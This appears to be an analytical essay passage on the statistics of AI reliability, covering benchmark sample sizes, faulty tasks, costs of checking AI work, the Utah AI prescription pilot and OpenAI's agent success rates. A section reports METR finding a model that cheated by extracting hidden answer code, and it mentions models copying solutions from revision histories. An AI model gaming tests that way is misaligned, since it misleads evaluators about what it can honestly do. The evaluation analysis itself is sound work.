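In one example, Miller calculates how many questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. His answer, 969, is too high because of an arithmetic error. He puts the variance of the difference on a single question at 1/9, but his assumptions give 1/12, for which 727 questions would be enough. His broader advice that new tests should have around 1,000 questions is still sensible.

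The reduction in tasks from pairing is harder to predict for pass-or-fail tasks when success rates are close to 100%. Suppose that people succeed at 95% of tasks and the AI at 98%. If the AI fails only at tasks that people also fail, about 250 paired tasks are enough. If its failures are unrelated to theirs, pairing doesn't help, and the comparison still needs about 585 tasks.

McNemar's test makes this comparison using only the tasks on which one side succeeds and the other fails. If the AI alone succeeds at *b* tasks and the person alone at *c*, the test divides (b − c)² by (b + c). A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used this test to measure the effect of cosmetic changes. The number of tasks solved in all three runs fell by 20 for Claude and by 10 for GPT-5, but only Claude's drop was significant.

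Two models tested on the same tasks can sometimes be told apart even when their intervals are wide. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complained that METR's intervals were too wide to separate models whose abilities obviously differ. A METR employee replied that most of the width comes from uncertainty about the tasks, so the differences between models are generally significant. A set of tasks that is unusually easy for AI raises every model's horizon but doesn't necessarily change their order.

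### Many runs of few tasks

All the run counts above assume independent results. Eight runs of the same task are not independent if some tasks are easy for the agent and others are hard. Survey statisticians handle this with a *design effect*. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, the equivalent number of independent runs is:

total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose an agent tries 30 tasks eight times each, and ρ is 0.6. The 240 runs are equivalent to about 46 independent runs (240 / 5.2). Running each task 100 times would raise this only to about 50, because the test would still cover only 30 tasks. Running 240 different tasks once each would give the full 240 independent runs.

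Repeated runs are still useful because they are the only way to measure pass^k, and because a firm that needs an agent for exactly those 30 tasks doesn't have to generalise to others. But 299 straight successes at one task show 99% reliability only at that task. To make the same claim about a kind of work, the tester needs 299 separate tasks drawn from it.

Different tasks can also be related. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled one model's standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 unrelated questions.

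*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how the number of templates affects the spread of scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template has many variants. When a small language model answered one problem from each of 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals did not account for this difference and contained the correct score only about half the time.

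The problem is much milder in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. The correlation between two tasks from the same project is typically only about 0.03. Even so, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole set.

A tester can't fully correct for this afterwards if her tasks come from very few sources. Qiu estimated the uncertainty with the common method of resampling whole projects. When all 40 tasks came from one project, the resulting intervals never contained the correct score, because one project gives no information about how much projects differ. Results from other systems can supply that information. With data from ten earlier systems, Qiu predicted the typical loss of precision to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects.

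### Faulty tasks put a ceiling on the score

More testing doesn't remove errors in the scoring. If 2% of tasks are impossible to pass, even a perfect system has about a 1 in 420 chance of 299 straight successes. A longer test would only add certainty that the score is below 99%. To certify 99% reliability, someone has to find and repair the faulty tasks first.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 older benchmarks for faulty questions. They gave each question to several AI models and inspected by hand any that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. In a sample of 300 maths word problems from the SVAMP benchmark, they removed 27 and corrected 3. This method misses any faulty question on which every model agrees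 with the answer key, so the true number of faults may be higher.

The share of apparent model errors that came from the benchmark varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Type of question | Share of apparent errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Maths word problems | 77% |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 48% |
| Winograd | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 10% |
| MMLU | High-school maths | 5% |

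After the cleaning, almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every benchmark. Some of these mistakes followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models gave the first event more than 85% of the time. A user who often asks that kind of question would find those models far less reliable than their average scores indicate.

The models date from January 2025 or earlier and are now obsolete, but the study also shows a limit of small tests. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, answered all 273 cleaned SVAMP questions correctly. By the zero-failure rule, this shows a success rate of at least 98.9% with 95% confidence. The largest of the 15 cleaned sets had 274 questions, so even a perfect score on any one of them could not have shown 99% reliability at that confidence level.

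Newer and harder benchmarks have worse faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, before counting any faults among the other 362. The audit also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the expected solution can pass a test that wrongly rejects other correct solutions, so a very high score on a faulty benchmark may be evidence of memorisation.

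OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If correct solutions always failed the broken tasks, an honest solver could not score much above 70%. Models were therefore passing some of the broken tasks.

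The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that are too strict, too vague or misleading. A model may sometimes guess what a vague task requires. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark, which the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories. The same faults would affect an engineer's score, so neither a high nor a low score on this benchmark is strong evidence of whether models are more reliable than people.

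### How should a tester count cheating?

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
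|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts runs in which the model cheated as failures. This suits a buyer who wants work that follows the instructions and has no use for a program that only passes the tests by cheating. But it may underestimate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out avoids assuming that it would have failed, but this left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the runs as successes measures the model's ability to get a passing score by any means, including cheating.

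More runs would narrow the interval under each rule but would not show which rule to use. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A tester would have to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks to measure how well the model performs without exploiting them.

### Comparing drivers by the mile

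Driving has no natural unit of success because almost every trip ends safely, so researchers count crashes per mile and separate them by severity. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars have 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles.

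Less serious crashes are more common, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles of driving. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, relied on this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They compared Waymo's cars with human drivers on three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag going off, and a suspected serious injury or worse. They took Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 from reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, and the human benchmarks from crash data for the same locations and the same types of road and vehicle.

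Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of all three. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower (95% interval 87% to 99%) and the rate of airbag crashes was 91% lower (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types, but this is weak evidence for the rarer types, since a study with few crashes could easily miss a real increase.

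One of the main objections to the study is that Waymo employees did the analysis and Waymo supplied the mileage. Another is that police records miss some human crashes, so any benchmark for injuries depends partly on an estimate of the missing ones. Errors in that estimate could hardly explain the result at intersections, because the reduction would still be 94% even if the human injury rate there were a third lower than the benchmark. A more important limitation is that human averages include drunk and distracted drivers and older cars. The study is good evidence that Waymo is safer than the existing mix of drivers on similar roads, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person in a new car.

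The miles are not fully independent either. All of Waymo's cars run closely related software, so one fault could cause crashes across the fleet. A software update could also make the earlier record a poor guide to the current cars.

A distance of 56.7 million miles is still very short for measuring death rates. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 54% chance of having no deaths.

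## What success rate does a job require?

The success rate a job requires depends on how much harm a failure does and on whether anyone catches it in time. A system that fails three times in four can be worth using if checking its work takes little effort, while the same job might require 99% success if nobody checks.

### Weighing the costs

Suppose that a firm can pay a person *h* dollars to do a job. An attempt by an AI system costs *a*, succeeds with probability *p*, and costs *v* to check. Assume for now that the checker never makes a mistake and that a faultless person redoes every failed job from scratch. The firm pays for an attempt and a check every time, and for the person only after a failure. Delegating is cheaper than using the person alone when:

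a + v + (1 − p)h < h

p > (a + v)/h

If an attempt costs $5, checking it costs $20 and having a person do the job costs $100, the system needs a 25% success rate to break even. A system that succeeds half the time lowers the average cost from $100 to $75.

Without a check, every failure reaches the customer and causes an average loss of *L*. People make mistakes too, at a rate of *e*, so a person's work really costs h + eL. Unchecked AI is cheaper when:

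a + (1 − p)L < h + eL

1 − p < e + (h − a)/L

If *L* is $10,000 and the person never errs, the system can fail at most 0.95% of the time, so the required rate is 99.05%. If the person errs 2% of the time, the required rate falls to 97.05%. A system that succeeds 97.5% of the time then makes more mistakes than the person, but its average job costs $255, including losses, compared with $300 for the person's. A system can therefore be less reliable than people and still be worth using, provided the firm counts its customers' losses as well as its own.

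Being cheaper than a person doesn't justify dropping the check, however. The next table gives the average cost of a job that a faultless person would do for $100:

| Success rate | AI with a perfect check | AI without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $100 | $7,505 |
| 50% | $75 | $5,005 |
| 90% | $35 | $1,005 |
| 99% | $26 | $105 |
| 99.5% | $25.50 | $55 |
| 99.9% | $25.10 | $15 |

At a 99.5% success rate, the unchecked system is cheaper than the person, but the checked system is cheaper still. Dropping the check saves money only if the failure rate is below v/(L − h), or about 0.2%. The 99.05% and 97.05% figures therefore matter mainly for work that nobody has time to check, such as approving a card payment within milliseconds.

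*GDPval* (2025), which describes OpenAI's test of AI on tasks from real occupations, makes the same calculation with time. It adds the model's running time, an expert's review time and, if the output isn't good enough, the time the expert needs to do the task. OpenAI announced that leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out the time spent reviewing and redoing work. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that including this time reduces GPT-5's speed advantage to a factor of between 1.12 and 1.39. Even a perfect success rate would raise the factor only to 3.6, because the expert would still have to review everything.

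The firm could let the system retry a failed job instead of handing it to a person. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of how firms divide work between people and AI, calculates the expected cost of retrying until success as the cost of one checked attempt divided by the success rate. In the example, that is $25/0.5, or $50, which is cheaper than the $75 expected cost of making one attempt and giving the job to a person if it fails. The required rate is still 25%, but the calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. This isn't true of System A, which fails at the same half of its tasks every time and would retry them forever.

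### When checking and repair cost more

METR warns that a long 50% horizon doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task, because some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. These are tasks where reliability is critical and success is hard to verify. METR gives no calculation, but the example above can produce a similar figure. If checking costs $95 or more, automating the task and checking the result never saves money, even if the system is perfect. The firm then has to rely on unchecked work, and if each failure costs $5,000, that work must succeed at least 98.1% of the time.

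Repairs can cost less or more than the original job. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical model of workers who use AI, considers a worker who can reuse parts of a failed draft. If reuse cuts the repair cost to $80, the required rate with a perfect check falls from 25% to about 6%. But METR expects that an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways that take more labour to fix. If a repair costs $120, the required rate rises to 37.5%.

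The checker also has to decide how long to look. Lijo treats checking as a search in which an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. With these figures, checking isn't worthwhile if fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. The ideal checker spends about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% contain an error, and less than a minute if 1% do. In both cases, 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error, so a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate until its drafts are no longer worth checking.

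This assumes the checker knows the AI's error rate. If 10% of drafts are wrong and she believes only 1% are, she saves about 12 minutes per draft but causes an average of 46 minutes of extra work later. Lijo tested the idea with an AI reviewer that compared AI-written briefs with company filings. When he told it errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment used a single AI model with explicit instructions about costs, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

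A firm can learn the error rate only by checking drafts. Lijo's worker would need to see 352 error-free drafts in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. The firm with the $20 check would need about 1,480 to show that it can safely drop the check.

### Retries with an imperfect checker

Real checkers let some bad work through. Suppose a system succeeds 50% of the time and its checker passes every good output and a tenth of the bad ones. Of 100 outputs, the checker accepts 50 good ones and 5 bad ones, so 91% of the accepted work is correct. Retrying the rejected work increases the amount of finished work, but still only 91% of the accepted work is correct, because the same proportions apply to each new batch.

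That holds if every task is equally hard. If half the tasks have a 90% success rate and half have a 10% success rate, the average is still 50%, but retries make the accepted work worse:

| Attempts allowed | Equally hard tasks: finished | Equally hard tasks: accepted work correct | Mixed tasks: finished | Mixed tasks: accepted work correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 91% | 55% | 91% |
| 2 | 80% | 91% | 67% | 87% |
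| 5 | 98% | 91% | 83% | 81% |
| No limit | 100% | 91% | 100% | 76% |

Most of the easy tasks pass on the first attempt. The later attempts go to hard tasks, where nearly half of what the checker accepts is wrong.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports the same problem in two sets of programming tasks whose tests don't cover every case. Weaker models were more likely to write wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of retries could bring them up to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong model. Once the researchers counted the harm done by wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

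An imperfect checker also raises the required success rate enormously. If the checker passes a share *f* of bad outputs and all the good ones, and a faultless person redoes the rejected work, delegation pays when:

1 − p < (h − a − v) / ((1 − f)h + fL)

With the original costs and a faultless person as the comparison, a checker who misses a tenth of the failures raises the required success rate from 25% to 93%. If the person errs 2% of the time, the required rate falls to 78%. The firm therefore needs to know what share of failures its checkers miss before it can judge whether a 50% success rate is good enough.

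### Chains of steps

Many jobs consist of steps that all have to go right. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the job succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Reaching the 99.05% that the unchecked job requires would take a success rate of about 99.99% per step. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives an example with 1,023 steps, where a 0.1% error rate per step leaves a 36% chance of solving the puzzle.

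The true success rate can be higher than that paper's formula gives if errors cluster in certain runs. For instance, if half of all runs have no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step runs succeed instead of the 37% the formula gives. The paper calls its formula an upper limit on the grounds that one mistake makes the next more likely, but mistakes after the first make no difference to a chain that needs every step to be right.

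Recovering from mistakes helps much more. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Software tests and error messages make recovery possible in programming, but an agent that has sent money to the wrong account may not be able to get it back.

Another way to correct errors is to have several copies of a model vote on each step. If three copies each err 1% of the time independently, two or more are wrong at the same step only 0.03% of the time, and a 100-step job succeeds 97% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that split the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, into tiny steps and had AI agents vote on each one. It completed more than a million steps without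 a mistake, while earlier attempts had gone wrong after at most a few hundred. MAKER shows that a system can achieve a tiny error rate per step when a task divides neatly and every step has a clear right answer. Voting would do little when all the copies make the same mistake, such as misreading the same clause in a contract.

Checking every step takes a lot of human time, but if only the end result is checked, one bad step can waste the whole attempt. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* sets out this trade-off. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each with a 95% success rate, and prompting and checking together take two minutes whether they cover one step or many. Including retries, checking every step takes about 211 minutes. Checking only at the end takes about 338 minutes, because fewer than 1% of complete attempts succeed. Checking after every 20 steps takes about 28 minutes. The saving depends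 on a two-minute check catching any mistake in the previous 20 steps.

### Handing over the hard cases

A system doesn't need a high average success rate if it can flag the jobs it is likely to fail. Suppose it succeeds at 99.5% of the easier jobs, which make up four-fifths of the total, and at 52% of the rest. Its average is 90%, and using it unchecked on every job would cost $1,005 per job. If it flags the harder fifth and a faultless person does those jobs instead, the average cost is $65 per job, less than the $100 for using the person alone.

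The system still needs a success rate of about 99%, but only on the jobs it keeps. After an attempt, handing a job over costs another $100, while keeping a failed result loses $10,000, so the system should hand over any job with more than a 1% chance of failure. If it hands over a batch of jobs that each have a 2% chance of failure, the person who receives them will find that about 98 in every 100 were already right. She may think the system is far too cautious, but handing those jobs over is the right choice at these costs.

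Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a firm could automate the half of the work in which an agent is most confident and send the rest to people. This requires good discrimination, meaning that the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. It can work even if the stated percentages are wrong, as long as the ranking is right. But discrimination has not improved noticeably on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models, so relying on an agent's stated confidence may be a poor way to reach a 99% success rate. A fixed rule, such as sending every payment above a certain amount to a person, may be safer.

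### What industries require

Rabanser and colleagues think the required reliability should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to someone who approves its work before it takes effect. They would not accept the same agent as a replacement for that person. This helps explain why programmers adopted AI coding assistants so widely even though the assistants make mistakes.

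Safety-critical industries set far stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues report that aviation aims for a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion per flight hour. They give a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000 for SIL 4, the strictest safety level in industrial control, though the exact limit depends on how often the safety system has to act. These targets cover only failures that could cause serious harm.

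Testing alone could never confirm the aviation target, because doing so would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Aviation standards therefore also specify the operating conditions and how engineers must verify the software. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this kind of target to AI agents, because what counts as a failure is often unclear and the tasks and conditions keep changing.

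*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum results, or *floors*, for AI agents at banks and other financial firms. The firm sets the floors before testing, and an agent that misses a safety floor can't receive a reliability profile, however good its average is. Most of the floors in the paper's examples are conditions, not percentages. For example, an agent that investigates possible money laundering must not invent facts in a report or try to contact a customer. It must also meet a mandatory threshold for recognising cases outside its remit, but the example gives no figure for this.

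Floors make up for a weakness in the cost calculation, which uses only the average loss. An average loss of $10,000 could mean losing $10,000 every time, or almost nothing 99 times and $1 million once. Both cases give the same required success rate, but a small firm might not survive the second. But an agent that attempts no forbidden action in 300 independent runs could still attempt one in nearly 1% of runs. Hsu and colleagues do not specify how many times firms should repeat a test when errors could be serious.

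The draft also proposes testing the human checkers. If approval records show that staff accept almost everything without looking, the agent counts as more autonomous than its official settings. To find out how much the staff miss, a firm would insert harmless but incorrect proposals and block them before they took effect. This would measure the *f* in the formula above, and the required success rate depends heavily on *f*. The proposal is a working draft for comment and does not bind any bank.

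### What firms demand before removing human review

There is little public evidence about what success rates firms require of AI, and much of it shows firms still having people review the AI's work. Hsu and colleagues note that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 AI-written code changes a week, all after human review. The clearest published plan for removing human review comes from Utah, where the company Doctronic began a trial in January 2026 of an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines.

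According to Fortune (2026), a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine before the system can handle that category alone. The company then checks a random 10%. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, instead reports that doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Both accounts specify how many reviews are required, but neither gives a required success rate. Even 250 renewals without an error would only show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 98.8%.

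In the first five months of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information. A second doctor then reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Before the results came out, Doctronic had claimed that its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time.

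The 97% figure is generous because it gives the system two chances to get a doctor's agreement. The 91% figure may be too harsh, since a request for more information doesn't prove that a renewal was wrong, and doctors disagree with one another. To tell whether the system is less reliable than a doctor, we would need to know how often doctors' own renewals would pass the same review. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

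The system handed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those handovers, or about 9% of all requests, overly cautious. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. This makes sense if a wrong renewal could do much more harm than an unnecessary review. About three months into the trial, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and at most a minor-to-moderate risk in the cases where the system and doctors disagreed.

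Utah's Medical Licensing Board still asked the state to suspend the trial, arguing that a renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient. Seven months in, doctors were still reviewing every case. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the state had pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on. If Doctronic does move to checking 10% of renewals, and 1% of all renewals are wrong, reviewers will see on average one of the ten errors in every 1,000 renewals, and the other nine patients will get their medicine without a review.

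## Do benchmark success rates hold in real work?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a report on the company's use of its own AI agents, estimates that in October they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Benchmarks had suggested a much higher success rate. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites an estimate that implies 80% success on tasks of about nine hours. He concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about what AI can do at work. The gap is probably real, but its size depends heavily on how one estimates human working time and draws the curve.

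### Why work may be harder than a test

METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. The paper lists several ways its tasks differ from real ones, which Witkin quotes in criticizing it. Software scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. The model doesn't have to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and few penalize mistakes heavily. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may not be clear what needs doing, goals can change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

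Training widens the difference between benchmark results and real work, because AI companies improve their models by having them attempt tasks that software can score and rewarding the successes. Any task that a benchmark can score automatically could also be used for this training, so models get a lot of practice at that kind of work. METR says this makes it hard to build an automatically scored test that doesn't overestimate real performance.

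Success rates also vary between fields. METR found horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models misread what was on the screen. Even within software, task length may be a poor guide to success. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, but it had no correlation with a model's success rate. The METR researcher who reported this could not explain it.

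Knowledge of the project matters most in comparisons between models and people. METR tests both on unfamiliar code, but a company's engineers may have worked on their code for years. A model could therefore outperform professionals on the benchmark and still do worse than a company's own engineers, even if it programmed equally well in both settings.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published its first set of figures in September in *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title. The figures cover tasks that its research staff gave to coding agents in the course of their work. An AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task had turned out and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and left out any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions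 or 50 users.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but the successes included work that a person had steered. Over the last six months of the data, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The November report gives success rates for agents working on their own, which is closer to how METR tests models:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
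|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also differ greatly between kinds of work. OpenAI gives 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), supply further rates from the same document:

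| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Some of these categories are broader than others, and some may overlap. Even so, a researcher who mostly asks technical questions will have a very different experience from one who mostly writes serving code, and the average won't match either researcher's experience.

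The average can also move when the mix of work changes, even if the agents don't. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the rates above would average 52%. If the share of serving code rose to three-quarters, the average would fall to under 39%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned which jobs suit an agent, which would raise the rate, but the September report found that they were also delegating more ambitious work, which would lower it.

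Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also distort the success rate. If 30% of the two-to-four-hour tasks were uncertain and the agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the success rate over all the tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. It would be near the bottom of that range if researchers tended to abandon failed work without comment.

A low success rate per attempt may also matter less than it seems, because someone who runs four agents on the same problem and keeps the best result needs only one to succeed. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. The reports don't show how often researchers run several agents on the same problem and keep the best result, so it's unclear how many of the failures mattered much.

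### Naam's comparison

Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering only one period, when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. From the two companies' data, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He labels only that figure as adjusted, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two companies.

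He measures benchmark performance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. Extending that relation to newer models gives 80% horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times as long as the one he found at OpenAI, and six hours, 41 times as long as the one at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100, although it warned that real tasks might take AI longer to master, and its forecasts have since been revised.

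A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, the horizon on real work would reach the benchmark's present level in about 20 months. Naam accepts that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly. His conclusion therefore depends on a further claim that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

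### How firm is an 80% horizon of 16 minutes?

The two published rates for October are enough to show how sensitive such a figure is. Place the 46% at 2 hours 50 minutes and the 35% at 5 hours 39 minutes, the geometric midpoints of the two groups, and draw METR's kind of logistic curve through them. The curve crosses 50% at 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. The match with Naam's figure is a coincidence, since his includes an upward adjustment and this one does not. Small changes in the assumptions have these effects:

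| Assumption | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Rates as published | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
| 38% success on the longer tasks, not 35% | 2 h 1 min | 7 min |
| 32% success on the longer tasks, not 35% | 2 h 21 min | 28 min |
| One request in ten is impossible | 3 h 1 min | 26 min |
| One request in five is impossible | 4 h 8 min | 44 min |
| Classifier wrong about 10% of successes and 10% of failures | 2 h 14 min | 26 min |
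| Classifier passes 10% of failures and makes no other errors | 1 h 42 min | 18 min |

An error of three percentage points in one rate can make the 80% horizon as short as 7 minutes or as long as 28, while the 50% horizon moves by only about ten minutes. The curve is so flat that a small change in its slope shifts the 80% horizon a lot. Success rates for tasks of a few minutes would determine the 80% horizon much more precisely than these two groups do, so the table overstates the uncertainty in an estimate that also uses short tasks.

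Impossible requests lower measured time horizons most at high success thresholds. If a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, and any real agent has an unadjusted 80% horizon of zero. Naam is therefore right to adjust for them, but the right adjustment depends on how common they are and on what one expects of an agent that receives a vague request. A good colleague would ask what the sender meant. If an agent does the same and then does the job well, a measure that counts only unaided work may still score the task as a failure.

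The classifier's mistakes flatten the curve of success rate against task length. If it misjudges one success in ten and one failure in ten, a true success rate of 45% appears as 46%, but a true rate of 87.5% appears as 80%. The measured 80% horizon is then the task length at which the agent's true success rate is 87.5%. Random mistakes in estimating human time also flatten the curve, as they do on METR's own tasks.

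A classifier that is too lenient would make the agents look better than they are. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. An AI judge could miss the same mistakes as the agent. OpenAI could check whether the classifier is too lenient by having researchers grade a random sample of the tasks without seeing its ratings.

### Whose 16 minutes?

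A minute of work at OpenAI may not equal a minute on METR's scale. METR's times come from professionals who are new to the code, and an expert who knows it might be up to ten times as fast. If the 16 minutes refer to an expert's time, the same work could take one of METR's contractors as long as 2 hours 40 minutes. The gap would then shrink from a factor of 33 to 3.3, and Google's from 41 to 4.1.

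Naam knows about this difference and argues that the gaps are much too large for it to explain. That's correct even with the full factor of ten. It is less clear that the factor should apply, because OpenAI describes its measure only as the time a human would take. If the classifier estimated how long a competent newcomer would need, its times are already on METR's scale and need no correction.

Naam's estimate for the benchmark side of the comparison is also an extrapolation. It relies on an index, and an error of five points in that index would double or halve the estimate. METR's longest 80% horizon on the chart Naam uses is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google. Using METR's figure avoids the index, but it compares OpenAI's and Google's agents with another company's model from early in the year.

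The gap at OpenAI is a factor of 1.5 if we use the measured four hours and apply the full factor of ten for expertise, and 33 if we do neither. The estimate of 1.5 is probably too low, because OpenAI's best model in October should have had a longer benchmark horizon than one from the spring, and a tenfold expertise advantage is the most that anyone has suggested. A gap of several times therefore seems likely, but we can't tell from the data whether it is a factor of 5 or 20, which would lead to quite different forecasts.

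### Is real work falling further behind?

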